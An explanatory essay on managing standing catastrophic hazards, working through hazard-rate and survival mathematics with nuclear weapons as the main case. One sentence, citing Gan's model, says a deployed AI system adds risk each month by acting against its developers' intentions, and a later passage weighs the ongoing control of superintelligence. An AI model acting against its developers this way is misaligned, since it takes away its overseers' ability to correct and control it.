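# Can Dangerous Technologies Be Managed Forever Without Being Eliminated?

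## What it means to live with a danger that is never removed

Some technologies are kept long after people have learned how much harm they could do. An air force keeps nuclear warheads in a bunker, a power company runs a reactor beside a river, and a laboratory stores live virus in a freezer. The owners have chosen to guard these things instead of getting rid of them, so somebody has to keep them safe every year, even after everyone who built them is dead. Nuclear strategists, safety engineers and philosophers have all asked whether a civilisation can go on like this indefinitely when the worst possible failure would leave no survivors. The same question now arises for advanced AI.

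### The basic terms

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) uses the standard definition of a hazard as a potential source of harm. A *standing hazard* is a potential source of catastrophe that people keep under control but have not removed. Asbestos in a school ceiling is a small, everyday example. The panels can sit there for decades, and they harm nobody while they stay intact.

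*Management* means working continually to keep the chance of catastrophe low while the source of danger remains. At the school, the caretaker seals the asbestos panels, inspects them every year and warns any electrician who wants to drill. *Elimination* means removing the source. A contractor would strip out the asbestos, and the inspections could stop. For weapons, it would mean destroying every weapon of a type.

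Managing a danger differs most from eliminating it when somebody stops paying attention. If a school keeps its asbestos panels and manages them, one careless caretaker can expose people to the fibres, however good the last ten caretakers were. Removing the panels ends that risk. Management may still be the sensible choice, since removal costs money and releases fibres into the air.

The *hazard rate* measures how well a danger is being managed. It is the chance that the catastrophe happens in a given period, if it has not happened before. For example, the hazard rate of death at eighty is the chance that someone who has reached eighty dies before eighty-one. Even when the rate is low, the risk accumulates over time. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of how fast AI laboratories should move, gives the example of a 1 per cent monthly hazard rate, which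 comes to about an 11 per cent chance of catastrophe over a year. The rate can also change. Better locks lower it and a political crisis raises it, so a low rate this year does not guarantee a low rate next year.

An *existential catastrophe* is human extinction, or an equally complete and permanent loss of humanity's prospects. *Existential Risks* (2002), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, lists death, permanent severe brain injury and a lifetime prison sentence as comparable harms to an individual. The last two help to explain why the definition includes more than extinction. The philosopher Toby Ord, in an interview with Andy Fitch, described what their equivalents might be for humanity. A collapse could ruin the environment so badly that the survivors remain foragers forever, or a totalitarian regime could gain power over the whole world that no one could ever escape.

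Greaves points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that humanity will eventually die out whatever anyone does, if only because the universe will run down. Extinction is therefore a catastrophe only if it comes early.

This threshold is much higher than the one for an ordinary catastrophe, which *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* sets at something like several million deaths or a severe disruption of the global order. A regional nuclear war could reach the lower threshold while staying well below the higher one, and a reactor accident would probably reach neither. Reactors still matter here, mainly because they give evidence of how well people look after dangerous things over long periods.

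### State risk and step risk

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguished *state risks*, which build up for as long as the world stays in a dangerous condition, from *step risks*, which occur once, when the world moves to a new condition. Some authors call state risks "state hazards" and step risks "transition risks." The Effective Altruism Forum's reference entry *State vs. step risk* credits Bostrom with the distinction but notes that Nick Beckstead had mentioned it in 2013.

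*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) illustrates both kinds of risk with a patient who has advanced coronary artery disease. Leaving the disease untreated is a state risk, because the chance of dying on any particular day is small but adds up over time. Bypass surgery is a step risk, because it concentrates a much larger danger into a single morning, and a patient who survives it can expect many more years in better health. The patient could also wait for a more skilful surgeon, which would make the operation safer but would mean more days with the disease.

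Delay affects state risks and step risks differently. The longer a state risk lasts, the more likely the disaster becomes, so people have a reason to end it sooner. In the EA Forum entry's example, an asteroid of a given size is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029. Step risks give people no such general reason to hurry, because their size depends on how well prepared people are when they take the step, and usually very little on how long the step lasts. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk* (2022) describes step risks as spikes around a single risky event.

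One technology can carry both kinds of risk. In Gan's model, an AI system already in use adds some danger every month it operates, because it has more chances to act against its developers' intentions. Training a stronger system adds the other kind of danger, in proportion to the gain in capability. A mountaineer also faces two dangers, one from each day spent high up and one from each stretch climbed. Climbing more slowly means more days high up, and the climb itself is just as dangerous. Climbers who stop avoid the danger of climbing while they stay put, but they are still in danger from being high up.

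The EA Forum entry also associates state risks with nature and step risks with human activity. Since human activity accounts for most existential risk, the entry concludes that most of the risk comes from moving into new conditions rather than from remaining in old ones. This association is too rough to apply to warheads.

People built nuclear weapons, and the cumulative danger from them grows with every year they exist. Building the first bomb carried a one-time "step" risk, but keeping bombs since then has carried a continuing "state" risk. Every lasting hazard that people create carries both, so a scheme that assigns each hazard to only one kind of risk can't describe them fully.

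A step can also lead to a new state risk. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk* treats the creation of superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, as a step after which total existential risk would probably stop rising, because either the catastrophe would already have happened or the superintelligence could prevent all others. That is plausible if the world is safe after the step. But if people had to keep controlling the superintelligence year after year, they would face another lasting danger.

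### Why recovery matters

Cars kill people every day, and societies keep them anyway. Society survives each fatal crash, investigators examine the wreck, and engineers change the brakes or the junction. A country could run its roads like this for a thousand years at a steady death rate. It could not do the same with a steady chance of existential catastrophe, because that catastrophe only has to happen once. In his 2002 paper, Bostrom called survivable risks "endurable", meaning that people can recover from the damage or find ways to cope with it, and risks that are not survivable "terminal".

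Recovering from failures also makes it possible to learn from them. Ord told Fitch that humanity has done well by trial and error, but that this method cannot work for existential risks because there is no next time after a failure. He suggested that pinning down a probability of about 1 per cent might take a thousand trials with ten failures among them. No existential catastrophe is on record, and none can be allowed to happen, so people who manage such a danger must reason from indirect evidence, such as smaller accidents and near misses (incidents that could have led to catastrophe but did not). Ord also conceded that institutions which can never allow themselves a single failure may overreach and do a different kind of damage.

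Humanity has survived natural dangers such as asteroids and supervolcanoes for hundreds of thousands of years, so these are unlikely to destroy it in the next hundred. Bostrom (2012), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, argues that new technologies don't offer the same reassurance, because humanity has no comparable record of surviving them.

The same paper quotes a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit believed most people see the biggest difference between peace and the first war. He thought the difference between the two wars was far greater, because only the second destroys all the history that might have followed. A reader who gives little weight to people not yet born can reject that ranking, but the point about management still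 holds because the second war would leave nobody to manage anything.

Much then depends on whether the survivors of a war that killed 99 per cent of people would rebuild. Bostrom thinks we might expect them to, even after a complete collapse of civilisation, and says that anyone who predicts a permanent collapse should explain why recovery would fail. So the dispute over whether nuclear weapons threaten an existential catastrophe or "only" the worst disaster in history is partly about facts.

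### Three separate questions

"Can we live with this?" can mean at least three things: whether management can last forever, whether it can last long enough, or whether it is better than the available alternatives. People who argue about the question often switch between these meanings.

"For ever" can't be literal, for the reason Greaves gives. A fair reading is "for as long as humanity could otherwise have lasted". On that question there are three well-known positions:

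- The nearest thing to a "yes" comes from the AI researcher Stephen Casper, in *Reframing AI Safety as a Neverending Institutional Challenge* (2025), who treats safety as permanent work for institutions, with no finish line.
- Ord's answer in *The Precipice* (2020), which Aird, in *What is existential security*, quotes at length, is "only if the risk keeps falling", because even a low yearly risk makes catastrophe practically certain if it stays level for long enough.
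- The "no" comes from the Canberra Commission on the Elimination of Nuclear Weapons (1996), which wrote that the idea of keeping nuclear weapons in perpetuity and never using them "defies credibility".

These positions conflict less than they seem to. Casper describes what the job demands, and the job could be never-ending even if nobody manages to do it. The Canberra Commission set a very strict test, under which a single use of a single weapon would count as failure. The Peace and Health Blog (2026) repeated the Commission's verdict thirty years later, and the former US defence secretary Robert McNamara echoed it in his warnings. Nuclear weapons could fail the Commission's test without ending humanity. Ord's standard is looser, since he accepts that some risk will always remain and asks only that the total over the whole future stay small.

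Whether management can last long enough depends on what people are waiting for. If the school is due for demolition in thirty years, the caretakers only have to manage the hazard until then, just as the patient only has to survive until the better surgeon arrives. For a dangerous technology, people might be waiting for a disarmament treaty, a reliable defence or, on the "time of perils" hypothesis, a general fall in existential risk once humanity has survived the present period. A hazard rate that would be intolerable over ten thousand years may be tolerable over fifty. But this argument works only if there is a reason to expect such a change and a rough date for it.

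Aird adds a case that Ord's answer omits. If the yearly risk were extremely low, it could stay constant and still add up to very little before some outside limit, such as the death of the last stars. The mathematics seems right, but it would be hard to know that the risk was that low. Bostrom observes that when an analysis gives a disaster a tiny probability, the chance of a hidden flaw in the analysis may easily be larger. We can trust a safety case that estimates one failure in trillions of years only as much as we trust the people who checked it.

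The remaining question is whether management is better than the alternatives, and the answer depends on what they are. A hazard rate that looks unacceptable by itself may still be the lowest available. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, criticise earlier economic work for assuming that a world without further technological development would be perfectly safe. If a risky technology already exists, stopping further development leaves its risk in place. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom argues that refusing to build superintelligence is also dangerous, because about 170,000 people already die every day and other existential risks continue, so the two paths have to be compared.

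The result of that comparison depends heavily on whose interests are counted. Bostrom's 2026 paper considers only people alive now, for whom a long wait means dying before any benefit arrives. If future generations count equally, a delay of many decades matters little next to even a small reduction in the chance of extinction, and Bostrom acknowledges that on this view very long delays can be the best policy in theory. Two people could agree on every hazard rate and still disagree about whether to keep managing a danger, remove it, or take a risky step in the hope of escaping it.

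## How small yearly risks add up

A hazard rate covers a single month or year, while a danger that nobody removes may last for thousands of years. Calculating the long-term risk from the hazard rate takes only simple arithmetic, but the results can be surprising. People also make mistakes by assuming that this year's rate will hold, or that they know what it is.

### Survival at a constant rate

Suppose a danger has a 1 per cent chance of destroying humanity each year. The chance of surviving the first year is 99 per cent, and the chance of surviving two years is 0.99 × 0.99, or about 98 per cent. The chance of surviving n years is 0.99ⁿ. It falls below 50 per cent after 69 years, to 37 per cent after a century and to about 0.004 per cent after a thousand years.

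A similar calculation works when the rate changes. *Survival Analysis Revisited* (2025), a paper on the statistics of falls, derives the general formula by cutting time into very short intervals. If the hazard rate at time t is h(t), the chance of surviving an interval of length Δt is about 1 − h(t)Δt, and the chance of surviving the whole period is the product of all these chances. When x is small, 1 − x is very close to e^(−x), and multiplying powers of e means adding their exponents. The product therefore becomes

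S(t) = e^(−H(t))

Here S(t) is the chance of surviving to time t, and H(t) is the *cumulative risk*, the hazard rate added up over time to t. With a constant rate r, H(t) is r × t.

H, the sum of the yearly risks, almost equals the chance of catastrophe when it is small. Over longer periods it overstates that chance, and it can exceed 1 because it is not a probability. For a risk of 1 per cent a year over a century, H is about 1, but the chance of catastrophe is 63 per cent.

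Solving the formula in reverse gives the highest constant yearly risk that still leaves a good chance of surviving a given period.

| Period to survive | Yearly risk that leaves a 90% chance | The same risk as odds | Yearly risk that leaves a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 0.1% | 1 in 950 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 years | 0.01% | 1 in 9,500 | 0.001% |
| 10,000 years | 0.001% | 1 in 95,000 | 0.0001% |
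| 1,000,000 years | 0.00001% | 1 in 9.5 million | 0.000001% |

A yearly risk that seems acceptable over one period can make survival very unlikely over a longer one. *Extinction risk and longtermism* gives the example of the Stern Review, a British study of the economics of climate change, which assumed a 0.1 per cent yearly chance of extinction. At that rate, humanity has about a 90 per cent chance of surviving a century, but less than one chance in 22,000 of surviving 10,000 years.

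It is also hard to show that a yearly risk is low enough. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (2026), a paper on long-term settlements in space, uses a design target of a 99 per cent chance of surviving a century, which allows a yearly risk of about 1 in 10,000. If engineers ran habitats for a total of E years without a catastrophe, they could be 95 per cent confident only that the yearly risk was below about 3/E. To show that it was below 1 in 10,000, they would need about 30,000 habitat-years without a catastrophe. They might accumulate those years by running 300 habitats for a century, but humanity has only one world to observe. At the same confidence level, about eighty years without a given catastrophe would rule out only yearly risks above roughly 4 per cent.

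In *Survivorship curves and existential risk*, Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, judged from the fossil record that natural species die out at roughly constant rates, though some data suggest the rate slowly rises or falls as a species ages. But he expects humanity's extinction rate to have risen recently, because each dangerous new technology adds a state risk to the existing ones.

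### When survival for ever is possible

Ord's warning in *The Precipice* about a constant yearly risk follows from the survival formula. At a constant rate, H grows without limit, so the chance of surviving for ever is zero. The chance is above zero only if the rate falls fast enough for H to level off at some number L, in which case the chance is e^(−L).

Textbooks usually leave out the hopeful case, in which something may last forever. Ord (2023) points out in *The Lindy Effect* that the standard definition of a hazard rate requires cumulative risk to grow without limit, which amounts to assuming that everything ends eventually.

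Eubanks (2008), in *Survival Strategies*, worked out what it would take for anything to last indefinitely, whether a civilisation or the data on a hard drive. He calls a sequence of yearly survival chances "survivable" if multiplying all of them together gives a number above zero. In his main example, the chance of surviving the first year is p. In the second year it is p^b, where b is a number between 0 and 1, in the third it is p^(b²), and so on. The powers shrink towards zero, so each year is safer than the last. The chance of surviving all of them is

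p^(1 + b + b² + …) = p^(1/(1−b))

Eubanks calls 1/(1−b) the "years at risk", meaning the number of years at the first year's level of danger that would be as dangerous as the infinite future. If b is 0.6, surviving forever is exactly as likely as surviving two and a half years as dangerous as the first.

Richard Garwin, who designed the first hydrogen bomb, used a very similar series. The Strategist's *Is nuclear war inevitable?* (2022) quotes his calculation that if the chance of nuclear war is 1 per cent this year, and each year people cut it to 80 per cent of the previous year's level, the total for all time is 5 per cent. The yearly risks are 1 per cent, 0.8 per cent, 0.64 per cent and so on, which add up to 1 per cent divided by 0.2, or 5 per cent. The exact figure, found by multiplying the yearly chances of survival, is 4.9 per cent, which rounds to Garwin's 5. In Eubanks's terms, b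 is 0.8 and the infinite future adds up to five years at the first year's risk.

Even halving the risk every year never gets it to zero, an argument that the same article attributes to advocates of abolition. But the risks of all the years together add up to only twice the first year's.

The result depends heavily on how fast the risk falls. If each year's risk were 95 per cent of the previous year's, instead of 80 per cent, the chance of a war at some point would be 18 per cent. At 99 per cent it would be 63 per cent. Avenhaus, Fichtner and colleagues (1989), in *The Probability of Nuclear War*, studied this family of models and also stressed the importance of the reduction factor. If the factor is constant, the eventual probability of war stays below 1 whatever the starting risk. But if the reductions shrink at a constant rate, the eventual probability is 1. Suppose the risk is first cut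 by 20 per cent, then by 18 per cent, with each later percentage cut nine tenths as large as the one before. A risk that began at 1 per cent a year would never fall below about 0.12 per cent.

Garwin's premise is therefore very hard to meet. The yearly chance of war would have to fall to about one in 5.6 million by the fiftieth year and about one in 390 billion by the hundredth. Nobody could verify figures this low because, as Bostrom points out, the analysis behind them could have hidden flaws. The Strategist's article concludes that people can live moral lives with a 5 per cent chance of nuclear war. That may be so, but the chance would be that low only if every later generation kept reducing the yearly risk at the same rate.

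### Why backup copies are not enough

Another way to make the yearly risk fall is to keep adding copies. In one of Eubanks's calculations, data is stored on drives that each have a 50 per cent chance of failing in any year. The owner adds one drive a year, keeps them all in separate places and rebuilds any that fail. The data would be lost in the tenth year only if all ten drives failed that year, a chance of about one in a thousand. The data has a 29 per cent chance of lasting for ever.

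*Indefinite survival through backup copies* (Sandberg and Armstrong, 2012) proved that even slower copying can work, since the number of copies needs to grow only with the logarithm of time. If each copy has a one-in-ten chance of being destroyed each year, a schedule that reaches about nine copies after a million years is fast enough.

Both results assume that the copies fail independently. Suppose there is also a one-in-a-million chance each year that a giant comet, Eubanks's example, destroys all of them at once. The chance of surviving n years is then at most 0.999999^n, however many copies there are. That limit is about one in 22,000 over ten million years, and zero over an infinite time. Sandberg and Armstrong call such dangers "common-mode" risks and expect them to dominate in practice, because with enough copies the chance that every copy fails separately is tiny. Spreading a population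 over many islands makes it safer from volcanoes, just as keeping the drives in separate buildings makes them safer, but it doesn't help against a weapon or a disease that reaches every island.

Eubanks concludes that a copying strategy must eliminate every constant chance of universal destruction and leave only chances that keep declining. This is the clearest mathematical argument for eliminating a standing hazard. If nobody can keep lowering the risk, the only way to stop H from growing is to remove the hazard.

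A civilisation that exists in only one copy must rely on prediction, and Eubanks uses a game to show why this is difficult. A player gains a year of life by acting on a safe turn and dies by acting on a deadly one. In one version, odd-numbered turns are safe, except that every odd multiple of 999 is deadly. A player who has learned that odd turns are safe can act on 499 of them and then die on turn 999. In a large and varied population, some members would happen not to act on that turn, and their descendants would survive. A lone player has to discover the exception in advance, from evidence outside the pattern that has worked so far. The player's predictions must keep improving for the yearly chance of survival to keep rising towards 1.

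### Surviving for ever and surviving for a long time

The condition that H must be finite applies to an infinite future and can be a poor guide to a finite one. If the yearly risk is 1 per cent divided by the year number, it is 1 per cent in year one, 0.5 per cent in year two and 0.01 per cent in year one hundred. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so the chance of surviving for ever is zero.

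But that sum grows very slowly. After a million years it is about 14.4, which makes H about 0.144 and the chance of survival about 87 per cent. The chance would not fall to a half for roughly 10^30 years, far longer than the universe's current age of about 1.4 × 10^10 years.

Suppose the risk falls very slightly faster, as 1 per cent divided by the year number raised to the power 1.01. Sandberg and Armstrong note that the total risk is bounded for any power greater than 1, and with this power the chance of surviving for ever is about 37 per cent. Over the first million years, however, the chance of survival is again about 87 per cent. The two schedules carry almost the same risk over any period that people could plan for, although only the second leaves any chance of surviving for ever.

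A danger can also meet the condition and still be almost certain to kill everyone. If the yearly risk starts at 10 per cent and each year's risk is 98 per cent of the last, H levels off a little above 5. The chance of surviving for ever is then only about 0.6 per cent, and most of the danger falls in the first century. Almost anyone would prefer the schedule that gives an 87 per cent chance of surviving a million years but no chance of surviving for ever.

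In *Evaluating the Infinite*, Ord (2025) discusses an even starker sequence, with risks of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. The chance of surviving the first n risks is 1/(n + 1), which approaches zero as n grows. Ord sketches a theory of probability in which the chance of surviving the whole sequence is infinitesimal rather than zero. This could help philosophers compare infinite futures, but it would not reduce the risks.

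If "for ever" means "for as long as humanity could otherwise have lasted", H only has to stay small until some distant but finite date. A very low constant rate can keep it small for that long, as Aird noted, while H can grow too large by then even if the rate is falling.

### When nobody knows the rate

All these calculations treat the rate as known. Suppose instead that it is constant but equally likely to be 1 per cent or 0.01 per cent a year. The chance of surviving 1,000 years is then about 45 per cent, which is the average of the chances at the two rates, nearly zero and about 90 per cent. Compounding the average rate, 0.505 per cent, gives about 0.6 per cent, which is far too low.

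If the yearly risk is equally likely to be 1 per cent or 0.01 per cent, the chance of surviving 1,000 years is about 45 per cent. That is the average of the chances at the two rates, which are 0.004 per cent at the higher rate and 90 per cent at the lower. Compounding the average yearly risk gives the wrong answer, because the true risk is assumed to be one of the two rates and not something in between.

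People also learn about the rate by surviving. After a century without a catastrophe, they should lower the probability that the true rate is 1 per cent from 50 per cent to 27 per cent, and after 1,000 years to about one in 21,000. This inference is more complicated when the catastrophe is extinction, because any observers who exist will find that their species has survived, whatever the rate was.

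In *The Lindy Effect*, Ord considers the case where the rate is equally likely to be anything from zero to some maximum K. The chance of surviving to time t is (1 − e^(−Kt))/(Kt), which is roughly 1/(Kt) once t is large enough. If K is 1 per cent a year, the chance of surviving is about 10 per cent for 1,000 years and 1 per cent for 10,000. Compounding the average rate of 0.5 per cent would give 0.7 per cent for 1,000 years and almost zero for 10,000. Ord notes that the economist Martin Weitzman found the same pattern for uncertain discount rates in 1998.

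To an observer who does not know the true rate, the danger appears to decline over time, roughly as 1/t. Ord explains that only the observer's estimate has changed, and the thing at risk has not become any sturdier. A government could therefore rationally lower its estimate of a danger every decade even if the people managing it got no better at their work.

This kind of uncertainty makes a very long future more likely but does not guarantee an infinite one. In the example with two rates, the chance of surviving 100,000 years is about one in 44,000, because even 0.01 per cent a year adds up. Averages also become misleading. Ord shows in *Evaluating the Infinite* that if every rate between zero and K is equally likely, the expected survival time is infinite, even though it is finite for each individual rate. The average is infinite because some of the possible rates are very close to zero.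 With K at 1 per cent, the median survival time is only about 160 years.

The same mistake appears in discussions of nuclear forecasts. *A nuclear war forecast is not a coin flip*, a post on the EA Forum, compares two ways of extending a forecast of 5 per cent a year, a deliberately high figure. Compounding that rate gives a 99.4 per cent chance of nuclear war within a century. Starting at the same rate but lowering it as peaceful years pass gives 83 per cent. With more realistic inputs, the figures are 76 per cent and 57 per cent, so war remains more likely than not even after the correction.

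A commenter on the post adds that the chance of a catastrophe can never exceed the chance that the world is vulnerable to it. For instance, Scouras (2019) argues in *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk* that there is no credible scenario in which a nuclear war kills everyone. Someone who thinks this is 70 per cent likely to be right should put the chance of nuclear war causing extinction at no more than 30 per cent over any length of time.

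The Strategist's article makes a different objection to coin-flip reasoning, which is that what happens in one year changes the odds in the next. It is responding to the novelist and scientist C. P. Snow, who concluded in 1960 that nuclear war within a decade was "a mathematical certainty", and to later campaigners who used the same phrase. It argues that war was less likely in 1963 precisely because it had been more likely during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962.

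This is a good reason not to compound one year's rate over millennia, but it does not refute the formula. A hazard rate is already conditional on the world having got this far without a war, and it can rise or fall for any reason. A war is still certain eventually if the rates add up without limit. The article also wrongly states that a 1 per cent chance of war in 40 years grows to 99 per cent after 8,000 years. The actual figure is 87 per cent, and reaching 99 per cent would take about 18,000 years.

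### Many actors with a small chance each

A single hazard rate for the world doesn't show how many people could cause the catastrophe. Sotos (2018), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, calculates the rate from the risk each of them poses. In his model, E actors each control some means of ending civilisation, and each has the same small chance P of triggering it in a given year, whether through malice, folly or accident. They act independently, and the first use ends civilisation. Sotos defines the end of civilisation as losing the ability to communicate between the stars, but he says the model would work equally well for extinction.

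Surviving y years requires that none of the E actors trigger the catastrophe in any year, so the chance of survival is (1 − P)^(Ey), where P is each actor's yearly probability of triggering it. The median survival time is about 0.7/(E × P) years, so doubling the number of actors halves it.

Sotos estimates that about two people could end civilization with nuclear weapons, the leaders of the United States and Russia. For civilization to have a median survival time of 1,000 years, each leader could have at most a 0.035 per cent chance of ending it in any year. Biotechnology could give many more people that power. Sotos counted about 180,000 people who had each written at least five papers on genetic techniques in eight years, though he says that far fewer were engineering organisms. He also imagines a future in which hospitals employ a million people to design therapeutic viruses. Even if each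 of them had only a one-in-a-billion chance per year of ending civilization, the median survival time would be 700 years, with a 1 per cent chance of the end coming within ten. Sotos doubts that human nature allows a lower chance per person.

The hazard rate rises with the number of actors, E. Sotos calculates that if E grows by 1 per cent a year, a median survival time of 600 years shrinks to about 190. He warns that the growth formula becomes absurd over long periods, since nothing grows exponentially for ever, but the direction of the effect is clear enough. To keep total risk finite, each actor's chance, P, has to fall faster than E rises. If E grows by 1 per cent a year, P would have to fall by about 21 per cent a year to match Garwin's yearly improvement.

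The weakest part of the model is P, which nobody has measured. If it were one in a trillion, civilisation's median lifespan with a million actors would be 700,000 years. Sotos also counts defences as lowering E, because an actor can no longer end civilisation with a weapon that a vaccine reliably stops. He argues that defences will tend to lag, since people must invent, manufacture and decide to use them before an attack spreads. His case is plausible for a new pathogen, but he concedes that it is speculative.

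Sotos also says that his survival times are the best case for a given average P, because any variation around the average would shorten them. This is true when P varies between actors. If two people each have a 50 per cent chance of triggering the catastrophe in a given year, the chance of surviving that year is 25 per cent. If one of them is certain to trigger it and the other is certain not to, the average is the same but survival is impossible. Uncertainty about a P that all the actors share has the opposite effect. As with the single unknown rate, it makes long survival more likely than the average suggests.

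### Early and late reductions

Because H adds up over time, the timing of a risk reduction matters. Sandberg plots the chance of survival on a logarithmic scale, so a constant hazard rate appears as a straight line sloping downwards. A higher rate makes the line steeper, and a reduction makes it flatter from that point on.

Suppose a state risk stands at 0.1 per cent a year. If people halve it now, the chance of surviving 1,000 years is 61 per cent. If they wait 500 years and then halve it, the chance is 47 per cent. To bring that chance back up to 61 per cent, they would have to eliminate the risk at year 500 instead of halving it. If they only halve it, survival to any date after year 500 is 28 per cent more likely with the early cut than with the late one.

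The advantage comes from the extra 500 years at the lower rate, so it depends on the reduction being permanent. A treaty that halved the same risk for only fifty years would reduce H by the same amount whenever it began.

Temporary reductions in risk can also achieve very little in the long run. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, argues that one mistake people make when they estimate the value of preventing existential catastrophe is to focus on cumulative risk instead of the risk in a particular period. If the risk were a constant 1 per cent a year, removing all of it for the next century would raise the chance of surviving 1,000 years only from 0.004 per cent to 0.012 per cent, because the following nine centuries would be as dangerous as before.

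A step risk appears on Sandberg's graph as a vertical drop. A step with a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe multiplies the chance of surviving to any later date by 0.9, whether people take the step this year or in three centuries. Sandberg therefore suggests that people may want to indefinitely postpone any step that doesn't lower state risk.

Delaying a step that would end a state risk prolongs exposure to that risk. If the 10 per cent step would remove a state risk of 0.1 per cent a year, each year of delay lowers the chance of survival by about a thousandth. Waiting another year therefore makes catastrophe more likely unless preparation during that year lowers the step's risk by at least about a tenth of a percentage point, for instance from 10 per cent to 9.9.

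## Nuclear weapons and the yearly risk of nuclear war

Nuclear arsenals are the longest-running attempt to manage a weapon that could wreck a civilisation. The United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan in August 1945, and no country has used one in war since. That makes eighty complete calendar years, 1946 to 2025, without nuclear use in war. Defenders of nuclear deterrence, the policy of preventing an attack by threatening a nuclear reply, take this record as evidence that the policy works. Critics attribute it to luck, and the record alone is consistent with both views.

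### What eighty years without nuclear war show

Suppose the chance of nuclear use is the same every year. The chance of getting through eighty years then depends on the rate.

| Yearly chance of nuclear use | Chance of eighty years without it |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.02% |
| 3.7% | 5% |
| 1% | 45% |
| 0.1% | 92% |
| 0.01% | 99% |

A yearly risk of 10 per cent is very hard to believe, since the chance of avoiding nuclear war for 80 years would then be only about 1 in 4,600. By convention, statisticians reject a rate if it would give the observed record a probability of less than one in twenty. Solving (1 − p)^80 = 0.05 puts that limit, the 95 per cent upper bound, at about 3.7 per cent a year. The record does not rule out any lower rate.

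The traditional way to get a single best estimate is a rule devised by the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. If an event has happened s times in n trials, the rule puts the chance of it happening next time at (s + 1)/(n + 2). With no events in eighty years, that is 1/82, or about 1.2 per cent. But the rule assumes that every yearly chance from 0 to 100 per cent was equally likely at the outset. In 1946, that would have meant believing the yearly risk was as likely to be above 50 per cent as below it. Another standard starting assumption, the Jeffreys prior, gives about 0.6 per cent. Since changing the starting assumption can halve the estimate, the data must do little to determine it.

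Eighty years without nuclear use is too short a record to distinguish a yearly risk of 1 per cent from one of 0.01 per cent. Such a record is only 2.2 times as likely at the lower rate as at the higher one, and it would have to last about 300 years before it favoured the lower rate by twenty to one. Yet the chance of getting through the next century without nuclear use is 37 per cent at the higher rate and 99 per cent at the lower.

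Which years to count is also debatable. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, Martin Hellman, a Stanford engineer who has studied nuclear risk since the 1980s, starts in 1955 because, he argues, deterrence needs two armed sides. That leaves 71 complete years and an upper bound of 4.1 per cent. In *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018) consider including the Second World War, which would give one nuclear war in the 72 years before they wrote, but they reject that rate. Nobody had nuclear weapons when that war began and only one country had them when it ended, so nothing quite like it can happen again.

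Another weakness of the calculation is that it assumes a constant yearly risk, when the risk has surely varied. Hellman guesses that the worst month of the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962 carried more than a tenth of the risk in the decades before and after it combined, although it made up only about 0.13 per cent of that time.

### Learning from partial failures

Until July 2000 no passenger had died in a crash of the supersonic airliner Concorde, so a simple count of accidents made it look like the safest aircraft in the world. After one crashed that month, the same count made it look like the most dangerous, because Concordes flew so rarely.

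Hellman uses the Concorde crash to explain how engineers estimate the risk of something that has not happened yet. A tyre burst on debris and ruptured a fuel tank, the leaking fuel caught fire, and the fire brought the plane down. No Concorde had gone through all of these steps before, but many had gone through the first ones. Their tyres had failed between ten and a hundred times as often as those of ordinary airliners, and more than a tenth of those failures had punctured a fuel tank. Engineers could have estimated the likelihood of the remaining steps from fires on other aircraft, and might well have grounded the fleet.

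For nuclear war, the equivalent of a burst tyre is a crisis. Hellman (2012), in *Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis*, goes through an estimate he first published in 2008. It covers only one route to war, a Soviet or Russian confrontation with the United States over Cuba, and breaks it into four steps:

1. Something happens that could set off a major crisis over Cuba. Hellman counted three such events between 1960 and 2010: the American missiles placed in Turkey from 1961, President Reagan's threat in the 1980s to blockade Cuba again, and the American plan for missile defences in Eastern Europe. Three events in fifty years is 6 per cent a year.
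2. The event turns into a crisis. One of the three did, so Hellman used one in three. Multiplied by 6 per cent, that makes a Cuban crisis about 2 per cent likely in any year, or one every fifty years.
3. Somebody in the crisis uses a nuclear weapon. Hellman put this at 10 to 50 per cent.
4. The first use grows into a full-scale war. Here too Hellman used 10 to 50 per cent.

Multiplying the low figures gives 0.02 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.02 per cent a year, and the high figures give 0.5 per cent. Hellman equated this range with the risk of living among 200 to 5,000 nuclear power stations, each designed to fail catastrophically no more than once in a million years. He regards the range as a lower bound on the total risk because many crises have nothing to do with Cuba.

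The inputs are much less certain than the multiplication makes them look. Baum and colleagues point out that, with slightly different luck, there might have been no initiating events, or five. Three events in fifty years are consistent, at the 95 per cent confidence level, with a true rate of anywhere from about 1 to 17 per cent a year. One of the three became a crisis, which is consistent with almost any probability that such an event will do so. Counting missile defences in Poland as an event that might have led to a crisis over Cuba also takes some judgement, and another analyst might leave it out.

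Most of the disagreement, though, concerns the third step. President Kennedy put the odds of war in 1962 at "somewhere between one out of three and even", according to his speechwriter. McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser, thought they were about 1 in 100, and another adviser, Douglas Dillon, recalled seeing no real risk of a nuclear exchange. Hellman discounted Bundy and Dillon because neither knew at the time that Soviet submarines near Cuba carried nuclear torpedoes, or that Soviet troops on the island had battlefield nuclear weapons. That is a fair reason to think they were too calm, but it doesn't show that the odds were above 10 per cent. If Bundy's 1 per cent is used as the low estimate, the bottom of the range falls tenfold, to 0.002 per cent a year.

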